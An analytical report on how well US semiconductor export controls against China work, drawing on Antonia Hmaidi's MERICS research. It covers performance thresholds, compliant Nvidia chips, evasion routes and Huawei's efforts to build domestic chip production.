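# Antonia Hmaidi on the effectiveness of US semiconductor export controls against China

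## Who Antonia Hmaidi is and what the US controls restrict

Antonia Hmaidi is a researcher at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. Hmaidi mainly studies the geopolitics of technology, China's pursuit of self-reliance in fields such as semiconductors, and Chinese hacking campaigns, according to the MERICS staff profile. A 2026 MERICS comment on memory chips, *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot to AI*, names Hmaidi as head of the institute's programme on science, technology and innovation policy. Hmaidi's views on whether US chip controls work are spread over several pieces, three of which contain most of the evidence. The first is a policy brief of April 5, 2024, *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which Hmaidi wrote alone. Hmaidi wrote the second, a comment of February 12, 2025, *US swings boldly to block China's AI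 progress*, with Wendy Chang, and the third, a longer report of July 2025, *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, with Chang and Rebecca Arcesati.

Export controls forbid selling certain goods, software or services abroad without a government licence. The controls Hmaidi writes about cover AI chips, the processors (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. They also cover the machines and software used to make these chips. The US government can impose them because most steps in making an AI chip depend on a few firms in the United States and friendly countries.

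### How an AI chip is made and used

Chip production starts with design, when engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three Western suppliers dominate the EDA market. Hmaidi names them as Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics (now Siemens EDA), and all three use US technology. Design needs less capital than manufacturing, and China has several firms that do it well, including Huawei and Cambricon. But Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi point out that these firms still depend on Western design software and on the chip architecture of Arm, a Japanese-owned British company.

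The finished design goes to a factory, or fab, which builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine prints the pattern with light, another machine etches the pattern into the film, and inspection tools check for faults. Each generation of this process is called a process node and has a label such as 7 nm, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. ASML of the Netherlands leads the lithography market, ahead of Canon and Nikon of Japan, and is the only company that makes machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It has never been able to sell an EUV machine to China. IAI's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) names two German suppliers that ASML depends on, Carl Zeiss SMT for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Fabs buy their other machines mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research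 and KLA in the United States or Tokyo Electron in Japan.

A fab without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines can still make 7 nm chips by using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made its early 7 nm chips with this technique, called multipatterning, so a ban on EUV machines alone does not stop a country from making 7 nm chips.

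Most designers of AI chips own no fab, so they hire a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at over 78%. Taiwan's lead is not in doubt, though Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and hardly a neutral source.

The processor also needs fast memory, because it sits idle whenever data arrive late. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory layers placed right beside the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists speeds of 25 GB per second for traditional memory and 3.35 TB per second for modern HBM, which is more than 130 times as fast. In 2023, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung held 53% and 38% of the HBM market, and the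 US company Micron held the remaining 9%.

In packaging, the last step of manufacturing, a plant joins the processor and HBM into one unit. China leads the world in ordinary assembly and testing for outside customers, but AI chips need advanced packaging, which Chinese plants still have to adapt to.

The packaged chips go into data centers, the largest of which held as many as 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2024. Training a model means adjusting its parameters on huge amounts of data. Many chips share the job and constantly exchange results, so the links between chips matter as well as the speed of each one. Running a finished model, called inference, depends more on memory. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi attribute the dominance of Nvidia, the US chip designer, partly to how easily its chips connect to each other and partly to CUDA, the programming platform for which developers have written most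 AI models.

### From one company to a whole country

The first of the controls targeted only Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications group. In 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, a list of organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence. According to MERICS, it did so because Huawei had violated sanctions on Iran. The listing hurt Huawei, which had 33 of its 92 core suppliers in the United States. But it left a large gap, because Huawei designed its own AI chips and the ban on sales from the United States did not stop TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, from making them.

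In 2020 the department closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. TSMC relied on American equipment in its production lines, so it now needed a US licence to work for Huawei. In a chapter of MERICS's *Staying focused* (2025), Arcesati and Hmaidi note that such a rule could in theory apply to most high-tech products, because few are free of US technology.

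Until October 7, 2022, any Chinese company that was not on the list could buy the best AI chips on the market. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Any buyer in China now needed a licence for chips above a performance threshold, and the Bureau would normally refuse it. Arcesati and Hmaidi describe this package as the first to limit chip exports to an entire country by a performance threshold.

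The package also targeted chip production. The Bureau restricted all sales to China of machines that only advanced fabs need. Many other machines are used for both older and advanced processes, so the Bureau placed an end-use control on them, which depends on what a product will be used for, regardless of who buys it. A Chinese fab could still buy an etching machine to make older chips, but not to make logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below. The Bureau also barred "US persons", which include American citizens and companies, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence.

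To comply with the country-wide control, an exporter has to know the product's specification and destination. An end-use control also requires the exporter to find out how the customer intends to use the product, which the customer may lie about.

Some companies complained that they had no time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on key machines and parts.

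### The threshold, and the chips built to pass under it

Under the 2022 threshold, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. The first was based on what the Bureau now calls total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The limit was 4,800. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

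Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the A100 performs twice as many operations, 624 trillion per second, and the result is the same. Its link to other GPUs runs at 600 GB per second. The A100 therefore slightly exceeded the first threshold and exactly met the second.

Nvidia responded by offering Chinese customers chips with slower links: the A800, a version of the A100, and the H800, a version of the newer and much faster H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the link speed of both as 400 GB per second. Their computing speed hardly fell. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives the H800 a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit. Nvidia could still sell the H800 to China because the controls covered only chips that also met the threshold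 for link speed.

The Bureau concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and on October 17, 2023 it removed link speed from the test. It had a second worry, which was that Chinese companies might train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. Simply lowering the TPP limit would have caught gaming chips and outdated models that nobody wanted to control. So the Bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres and serves as a rough sign of how modern a chip is. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sets out the resulting limits for data center chips:

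| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | full licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | expedited licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | expedited licence |

Within weeks Nvidia announced the H20, an H100 with fewer working cores. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

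148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below 2,400. At 2,400, a density of 1.6 would have triggered the licence requirement, but below that the threshold is 3.2, which a chip with the H20's TPP avoids if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres. Switching off cores reduces a chip's computing performance but not its area, so the H20 keeps the H100's die area of about 814 square millimetres. This gives it a density of about 2.9, and Nvidia could sell it without a licence until April 2025.

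Both the H800 and the H20 were legal when Nvidia designed them, but the 2023 rule was much stricter than the 2022 rule. Nvidia only had to give up some link speed on the H800 to meet the 2022 rule, whereas the H20 lost about 85% of the arithmetic performance to meet the 2023 rule. The H20 kept its HBM, however, and remained useful for inference. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the control threshold to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

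In the 2023 update, the Bureau extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to buyers headquartered in China. This was to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centers abroad with chips they could not import. They could still rent computing power from foreign cloud providers. The update also added a warning sign for foundries. If a customer's design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry has to investigate before it makes the chip.

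### Memory and tools in the 2024 update

Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies could still import high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to build rivals to the H100, although the H100 itself was already restricted. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that Huawei bought most of its HBM from Samsung. On December 2, 2024, the Bureau restricted sales to all of China of HBM that moves more than 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre of its area. HBM2, a type from 2016, falls below this limit and can still be sold under certain conditions, including that the buyer not put it into AI chips. All newer types exceed the limit. The Bureau could apply the restriction to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule because both companies manufacture with US equipment.

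The Bureau used the same rule to close a gap in the controls on tools. American toolmakers had expanded their factories outside the United States and could legally supply Chinese fabs from there. Under the rule, a machine may need a US licence if it contains even one chip made with US equipment, and in 2024 practically every chipmaking machine in the world did. The Bureau exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most EU members, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The update also added more types of machine to the controls, often with the declared aim of making multipatterning harder.

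The last gap was that Huawei and other restricted firms had bought equipment through unlisted partners and shell companies. The Bureau responded by adding 140 organisations to the Entity List. It placed 16 Chinese entities under an especially strict version of the foreign direct product rule.

### What the controls are meant to achieve

When the Commerce Department presented the 2022 package, it said it wanted to restrict China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips with military uses (quoted in the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls*, 2022). In 2023, the Bureau reasoned that China could use advanced chips to train AI models, which could help it design and use better weapons. The government also wanted American companies to keep selling less advanced products in China, so large sales of permitted chips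 do not in themselves count against the policy.

US officials have sometimes described aims broader than the military one. The Congressional Research Service also lists preserving American leadership in chips and AI among the goals. Arcesati and Hmaidi asked Washington to define its security objectives more precisely and to separate them from commercial ones. Their request was about winning over allies, but the distinction matters just as much for judging results, because a policy can delay Chinese weapons without preserving Nvidia's lead, or the other way round.

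Whether the controls achieve their stated military aim depends on three questions: whether restricted chips and tools still reach China, what China can make without them, and whether a shortage of chips slows Chinese AI. The first two follow from the words "purchase" and "manufacture". The third matters because keeping chips out of China serves the stated aim only if Chinese AI is weaker as a result. In 2023, CSET's analysts called the controls' effect on China's military use of AI an open question.

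## How restricted chips and tools still reach Chinese firms

In February 2025, Hmaidi and Chang judged that the US strategy of restricting named companies and particular end uses had produced "mixed results" because Chinese buyers evaded the restrictions. Buyers hid who would use a product or for what purpose, and they bought chips and chipmaking machines through third countries and companies not on the Entity List.

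But a good deal of restricted technology reached China without anyone breaking a rule. There are at least five routes, and a measure that closes one of them can leave the others open:

| Route | Legality | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling before a rule takes effect | legal | less warning; limits on spare parts and repairs |
| Buying chips designed to fall below a threshold | legal until the threshold changes | a stricter threshold |
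| Renting chips through foreign clouds | generally legal until November 2026, now restricted above a certain size | controls on who uses a chip after its sale |
| Buying through unlisted affiliates | legal unless the goods are meant for the listed firm | restrictions on everything a listed firm owns |
| Smuggling | illegal | inspections, prosecutions, location tracking |

### How large each route is

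Stockpiling works because companies often see a new rule coming and can keep what they have already bought. Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers reportedly began hoarding HBM in early 2024, months before the United States restricted it that December. The December rule then gave suppliers another month to deliver, according to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the rule by the US research firm Rhodium Group.

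Chinese customs data give indirect evidence of which chipmaking machines reach Chinese firms. Rhodium Group found that the average price of the lithography machines China imported rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024. ASML's average worldwide price for machines other than EUV rose by only about 20%, so inflation explains little of the increase. It came mostly from Chinese fabs buying more advanced machines. These machines still need spare parts and repairs, which gives the United States and its allies some leverage after the sale.

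The largest flow with a known size is of chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. Chang and colleagues report that Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. The US government stopped these sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, but in January 2026 it made the H200, a far more powerful chip, eligible for licensed sale. Licensed sales add to China's computing power, but they result from US policy rather than evasion of the controls.

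A Chinese company can also use an AI chip without owning it, by renting time on one in a data center in Malaysia, for example. Controls on shipments to China do not stop this, because the chip never enters the country. Hmaidi and Chang called foreign cloud services an easy way for Chinese companies to keep using the technology. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance". Neither text estimates how much computing power Chinese firms rent, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) gave no figure when it announced a rule on remote access in November 2026. Rented chips do not appear in Chinese customs data either, so this route could be much larger or smaller than the others.

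Listed firms can buy through affiliates because the Entity List applies only to the companies it names. If Huawei is listed and a company it owns is not, a supplier can sell to that company without the licence it would need to sell to Huawei. The sale is illegal if the supplier knows the goods will go on to Huawei. There is no good figure for the value of such sales. The 140 organisations that the Bureau listed in December 2024 are a poor guide, because it listed many of them as chipmakers or toolmakers in their own right. The 16 under the strictest rule are a better one, since they are mainly Huawei-linked fabs and research centres and subsidiaries of SMIC, China's leading foundry.

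The evidence on smuggling comes mostly from criminal cases. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes two from March 2026. In the larger one, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues over a scheme worth $2.5 billion. The three allegedly diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, using forged documents and dummy equipment to get past audits. Days later, the authorities arrested three people who had ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and had allegedly falsely certified that the servers were not going to China.

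The second order cost about $227,000 per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, or about 88,000 GPUs if each server held eight, as is common. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a single smuggling ring could matter. If the GPUs were as fast as H100s, they would have more than half the arithmetic power of all the H20s that Nvidia sold in China in 2024. But the arrests may not lead to convictions, and investigators surely miss some schemes, so the cases don't establish a total or even a firm minimum.

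### Where DeepSeek's chips came from

The Chinese startup DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as far more expensive models, which set off a debate about whether the export controls work. The answer depends partly on how DeepSeek got its chips.

According to Chang and colleagues, DeepSeek claimed that it needed only 2,048 Nvidia H800s to train R1. Nvidia made the H800 to get around the 2022 threshold, and Washington did not ban it until October 2023. If DeepSeek bought its H800s before then, the purchase was legal, and preventing it would have required a stricter threshold rather than better enforcement.

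DeepSeek reportedly also had access to 10,000 A100s, which are less powerful but fell under the controls a year earlier, in October 2022. Chinese firms could legally stockpile A100s before then, but later purchases would have needed a licence. Chang and colleagues don't say when the chips were bought, so it is unclear from their report whether they were legal.

Others estimate that DeepSeek had many more Nvidia GPUs than this, and some members of Congress have started an investigation into possible smuggling. But a higher number would not prove smuggling, because DeepSeek could have bought H20s legally until April 2025 and rented other chips abroad. To show a violation, investigators would need to know which chips DeepSeek had and when it got them. So far, DeepSeek is stronger evidence of gaps in the early rules than of successful smuggling.

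### Why Chinese firms hide their progress

In the 2024 brief on Huawei, Hmaidi argues that the Entity List gives Chinese companies a reason to hide what they are doing, and that this makes the controls harder to apply.

A successful Chinese chip company may earn a place in a national team, a group of firms to which the state gives roles in building a domestic supply chain. Members receive subsidies, such as the 1.95 billion yuan (about $282 million) that SMIC received in 2022. But success may also get a company onto the US Entity List, as happened to SMIC in 2020. Hmaidi argues that a company that wants the subsidies without the listing has to keep its achievements quiet. She finds that Chinese companies avoid making their national team roles public and that Beijing has become more guarded about assigning them. Tencent, for instance, gave few details when it designed its own video chip.

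Huawei has reason to be secretive about its fabs, because it has been on the US Entity List since 2019 and the fabs need foreign machines. Hmaidi writes that Huawei is building or supporting five fabs under other companies' names. The evidence for this is press reporting, as one would expect if Huawei is hiding its role.

When an unlisted Chinese fab that says it makes older chips places an order with a foreign toolmaker, the toolmaker has to find out whether Huawei is behind the fab and what the machines will really produce. China's anti-espionage law makes this research difficult. Even seeing the production line may not be enough, because some Chinese companies have built fabs for older chips next to advanced ones and connected the two with what Rhodium Group calls a "wafer bridge". Western governments have similar difficulty, and Hmaidi reports that many of them were surprised when Huawei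 announced a domestically made specialised chip.

Hmaidi concludes that this undermines Washington's "small yard, high fence" approach, which strictly controls a few technologies and allows normal trade in everything else. The approach only works if suppliers can tell which sales the controls cover. Otherwise, a machine they sell as part of normal trade may end up making chips for the military.

The argument is more convincing for chipmaking tools than for AI chips. Any buyer in China needs a licence for an AI chip above the threshold, so a Chinese company evading the controls has to hide that the chip is going to China. Posing as another Chinese company does not help. The incentives also do not all favour secrecy. Huawei said little about its Mate 60 Pro phone, which contained an advanced domestic chip, but Chinese commentators celebrated it openly.

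Supporters of the controls could accept the whole argument and conclude instead that the rules should be broader or better enforced. If suppliers cannot tell Chinese fabs apart, a rule that covers all of them would remove the need to. The Bureau took some steps in this direction in December 2024. It told suppliers to treat a physical connection to an advanced fab as a warning sign. Suppliers must also notify the Bureau within one business day if they learn that a machine they sold for older chips is making advanced ones.

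There is some evidence that broader rules help. In Rhodium Group's data, the average prices of China's tool imports peaked in late 2023 and then levelled off, after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had coordinated their restrictions. Hmaidi and Chang expected the later plan for country-wide quotas to be effective, though blunt. But broader rules may also lead some suppliers to give up legal business in China because they cannot rule out that a customer is working with Huawei, which would give Chinese fabs another reason to buy domestic machines.

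### Enforcement in 2026

The US government has a rule against purchases through affiliates but is not applying it. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. It would make it harder for Huawei to buy through subsidiaries, but it would not cover a fab that Huawei only finances or directs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule after about six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce between the two countries.

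The Bureau has been stricter on cloud access. While Congress was still considering a bill, the Bureau issued a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. Foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese if their ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Data centers that share workloads count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

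At the H800's TPP of about 15,800, the limit equals roughly 760 chips. The cluster that DeepSeek says it used for R1 comes to:

2,048 × 15,800 ≈ 32.4 million

A Chinese company that rented such a cluster abroad would exceed the limit by a factor of 2.7. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind open to challenge.

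The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. The Bureau was concerned that buyers there would pass the chips on. Hmaidi's argument seems to call for this broader kind of rule, because it applies to a whole country and does not depend on spotting dishonest buyers. The limit on cloud access, by contrast, depends on what the supplier knows about a data center's customers, so concealment remains a problem.

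Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had not knowingly diverted any chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain and attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

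Huang also described how hard it is to check. Nvidia had tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was buying billions of dollars' worth. Data centers often leave the computers in their boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at all the boxes, so it stopped selling to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. He is not a neutral witness on Megaspeed, since he had a relationship with one of its executives and did not report it to Nvidia's board. His general admission is more credible because it goes against Nvidia's interests, but it does not show how many chips smugglers have moved.

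Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which Kozlowskyj says would put location trackers on advanced chips. Inspectors could then check where chips are without relying on a customer's paperwork or permission to enter a warehouse. If the trackers need power, however, they will not work on chips that are still in their boxes.

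## What China can make for itself

The more Chinese firms can make for themselves, the less smuggling and cloud rental matter. According to Hmaidi, much of this capacity depends on Huawei, which used to design chips for TSMC to manufacture and now organises a large part of China's chip industry.

### Huawei and the national team

Hmaidi describes Huawei as the leader of the national team for semiconductors. Bloomberg and others reported that top officials in Beijing directly ordered it to lead on chip manufacturing. Huawei invests in suppliers and coordinates their work, and Hmaidi compares it to Samsung, the South Korean conglomerate. A group this broad can fund a loss-making business for years, as advanced chipmaking requires, but Hmaidi does not think this is enough on its own.

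Huawei makes many of these investments through Hubble, a company it founded in 2019, the year the US added Huawei to the Entity List. Hubble invested in 28 chip-related firms in 2021. In MERICS's September 2024 *Profile* of Huawei, Hmaidi put Hubble's portfolio at 97 companies. Hubble often invests alongside a state-owned fund in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city.

Huawei has also reportedly received 215 billion yuan (about $30 billion) from the central and Shenzhen governments since 2021 to build its own fabs or help other companies build theirs. That is more than the 204 billion yuan in the second phase of the "Big Fund", the central government's main investment fund for the whole chip industry. The 215 billion figure comes from press reports, so it is only a rough guide.

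Some of this effort goes into design software. In March 2023 Huawei announced that it would work with Chinese companies on software for designing 14 nm chips. That software would not be enough for Chinese AI chips, which are already at 7 nm.

China is also preparing to lose access to Arm. Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic commands that software can give it. Most phones use Arm's, while most laptops and desktops use x86, which belongs to Intel. Arm relies on US intellectual property, so it has to follow US export controls, and it cut Huawei off. RISC-V is an open-source alternative. Its foundation moved to Switzerland in 2019 so that the US government could not sanction it, and Alibaba and Tencent are reportedly responsible for developing RISC-V designs that other Chinese firms can use. For now, RISC-V is mainly a fallback. In 2024, Hmaidi judged it not mature enough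 for AI and noted that Chinese companies still used Arm when they could. Alibaba, for example, made its Yitian 710 data center chip compatible with Arm.

### The Mate 60 Pro

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a Chinese 5G chip called the Kirin 9000S. HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, developed the chip's processor core, graphics unit, modem and AI accelerator. The chip was reportedly made on SMIC's 7 nm-class process, though Hmaidi could not tell whether the fab belonged to SMIC or Huawei. Other parts came from Chinese firms, many of which had investment from Hubble, Huawei's investment arm, but the memory came from a stockpile of South Korean chips.

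The phone showed that China could make 7 nm chips without EUV machines. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that the Commerce Department had set its 2022 limits too loosely, and pointed out that Chinese companies were still importing billions of dollars of advanced chipmaking machines. But the phone is a weak test of the 2022 controls. It came out less than a year after them, and fabs need time to install and tune new machines, so SMIC probably used equipment it had bought before the controls.

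China still needed foreign suppliers to make the phone. The best Chinese lithography machines could only make 90 nm chips at the time, so the machines that printed the Kirin must have been foreign. Huawei also depended on Korean memory, though this dependence may be easier to overcome in phones than in AI chips. According to MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an online overview, China's share of the world memory market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years. Most of the growth came from one company, CXMT, which mainly makes older types of memory.

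It is also hard to infer much about AI chips from a phone chip, because AI chips are far larger and a larger chip is more likely to contain a fault. In the simplest model, faults fall on the wafer at random, and the share of chips without a fault is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of faults per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose there are 0.2 faults per square centimetre:

Phone chip of 1 cm²: e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%

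AI chip of 8 cm², about the size of an H100: e^(−1.6) ≈ 20%

The fault rate is invented, and designers can make some faulty chips usable by switching off the broken parts. But the example shows how a fab could supply the chips for a popular phone and still struggle to make AI chips.

### SMIC and the machines it needs

SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips when Chang and colleagues wrote in July 2025, and all Chinese designers of AI chips were competing for its limited capacity. Huawei has an advantage as leader of the national team. Chang and colleagues cite Hmaidi's 2024 brief for the claim that Huawei has access to up to 70% of SMIC's capacity, but the figure is not in the edition from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). Huawei probably does get priority, but the 70% figure should carry little weight until its source is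 found.

MERICS puts SMIC roughly five years behind TSMC, which is how long SMIC took to match the 7 nm process TSMC introduced in 2018. TSMC has improved its processes several times since. SMIC still could not go beyond 7 nm in December 2025, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. McGuire attributes this to the controls on chipmaking tools. The Straits Times reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that Huawei has since announced LogicFolding, a technique for improving chips without the best machines.

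Even the 7 nm output is uncertain, because SMIC may not have made some of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Chang and colleagues mention credible rumours that Huawei had used TSMC in violation of US controls. McGuire states that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's 910C contains two dies, so this would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips. Estimates of Huawei's entire production in 2025 mostly range from 200,000 to 400,000. Some Ascend chips may therefore be evidence that Huawei evaded the controls rather than that China can make such chips itself.

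To expand without imports, SMIC would need Chinese lithography machines. In 2003, officials gave Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) the task of developing them. Two decades later, Hmaidi rated SMEE's products as roughly on par with 20-year-old technology. The company had been promising a machine for 28 nm chips since 2018, and press reports of a breakthrough in late 2023 were still unconfirmed when Hmaidi wrote. Huawei has also been working on lithography. Its investment arm, Hubble, backed a maker of lithography light sources in 2021, and a year later Huawei registered a patent for a light source that could work in an EUV machine. According to the journal American Affairs, about thirty organisations linked to Huawei work on advanced lithography.

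In September 2025 SMIC began testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup. Immersion machines print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and with multipatterning this one is supposed to make 7 nm chips. MERICS cautions that years can pass between testing a machine and using it for volume production. If the machine succeeds, SMIC could use it in place of imported ones to make 7 nm chips, which it can already produce. That would help SMIC make more chips but not necessarily better ones.

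SMIC would also need Chinese versions of its other tools. Chinese firms have 11% of the market for etching machines, but MERICS notes that their machines often cannot replace foreign ones.

### Memory and packaging

Memory may limit Huawei even more than SMIC does. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million Ascend dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM. If all the dies were for 910Cs, they would be enough for 750,000 chips, so at least 60% of the potential output would be unfinished for lack of memory.

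Chang and colleagues write that Huawei, besides stockpiling Korean HBM, was developing its own with the Chinese company Tongfu. They cite a 2025 news story about trial production of HBM2, an older type.

Huawei has made progress since then. Its current generation of chips, the Ascend 950, is the first with memory that Huawei designed itself, according to The Straits Times. But Huawei has revealed little about how this memory is produced, and designing it doesn't guarantee a sufficient supply. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT, the version with faster and larger memory, by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. The shortage may well be of HBM, though Huawei could be short of other parts.

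Packaging looks easier to fix. Huawei needs advanced packaging for the 910C, which joins two 910B dies because SMIC's manufacturing limits make it difficult to produce a better single die. KrASIA's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes how Huawei supported SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company that now offers an alternative to TSMC's packaging technology. SJ Semiconductor's peak capacity is about a tenth of TSMC's. An industry executive told KrASIA that progress is easier in packaging than in advanced chip manufacturing.

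### The Ascend chips and their software

TSMC manufactured Huawei's original 910 until the foreign direct product rule stopped it. In 2022 Huawei redesigned the chip as the 910B for production at SMIC. The 910B is faster than the 910 but has fewer cores on a larger die, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of production problems. Its specifications roughly match those of Nvidia's A100, which they date to 2019, though Nvidia released it in 2020.

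The 910C's specifications are close to the H100's, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers put its actual performance at 60% of the H100's. Chang and colleagues report that DeepSeek considered the chip inadequate for training.

The Ascend 950 is newer than the 910C but has a lower TPP. McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips, and that most or all of the earlier ones may have come from TSMC. Analysts in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) still consider the 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 "by some measures". TPP cannot be one of those measures, because the H200 is about as fast as the H100, and McGuire expects no Huawei chip to beat it before the Ascend 960.

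Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs, while the Nvidia system it competes with has 72 chips. CloudMatrix needs far more electricity, but electricity in China is plentiful and subsidised. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) reports that Huawei introduced a faster system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, in September 2026 and will soon allow customers to link as many as 100,000 chips.

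This approach makes the chip shortage worse. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center in Inner Mongolia. McGuire's middle forecast for 2026 is 500,000 Ascend 950s of all versions, so this data center alone would need almost a third of them.

Software is another weakness, because Nvidia's CUDA platform is so widely used. The Chinese designer Moore Threads offers a compatibility layer that lets developers run CUDA code on its chips without rewriting it. But the layer needs constant maintenance because Nvidia regularly updates CUDA, and it will always be less efficient than a good native platform because Nvidia optimises CUDA for its own chips.

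Huawei built its own platform, CANN, which avoids this problem but requires developers to adapt their models. Chang and colleagues found that developers were reluctant to do so. Huawei's chips crashed often and at random, according to a 2024 *Financial Times* article, though the software has probably improved since. A model that ran on the 910B would also need significant changes to run on a later chip. DeepSeek plans a data center with 160,000 Huawei chips, so it presumably expects to be able to use them. But it wants them for running models, and in September 2026 leading Chinese labs still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips.

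### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Udinmwen reports in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (2026) that Huawei's Xu Zhijun has thanked the US government for enabling China's chip supply chain to grow. Huawei has an obvious interest in portraying the restrictions as a failure. Hmaidi makes a more careful version of the argument, attributing Huawei's rise to both US restrictions and Chinese state support.

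According to Hmaidi, earlier self-reliance campaigns won little support from private companies. Businesses across the economy now support self-reliance, partly because the government has more ways to influence them but mostly because they saw what happened to Huawei. A company that could suddenly lose its American suppliers has a reason to try a Chinese one, even if the product is worse. Fuller (2021) had already argued in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* that wider sanctions would make firms more willing to cooperate with Chinese efforts.

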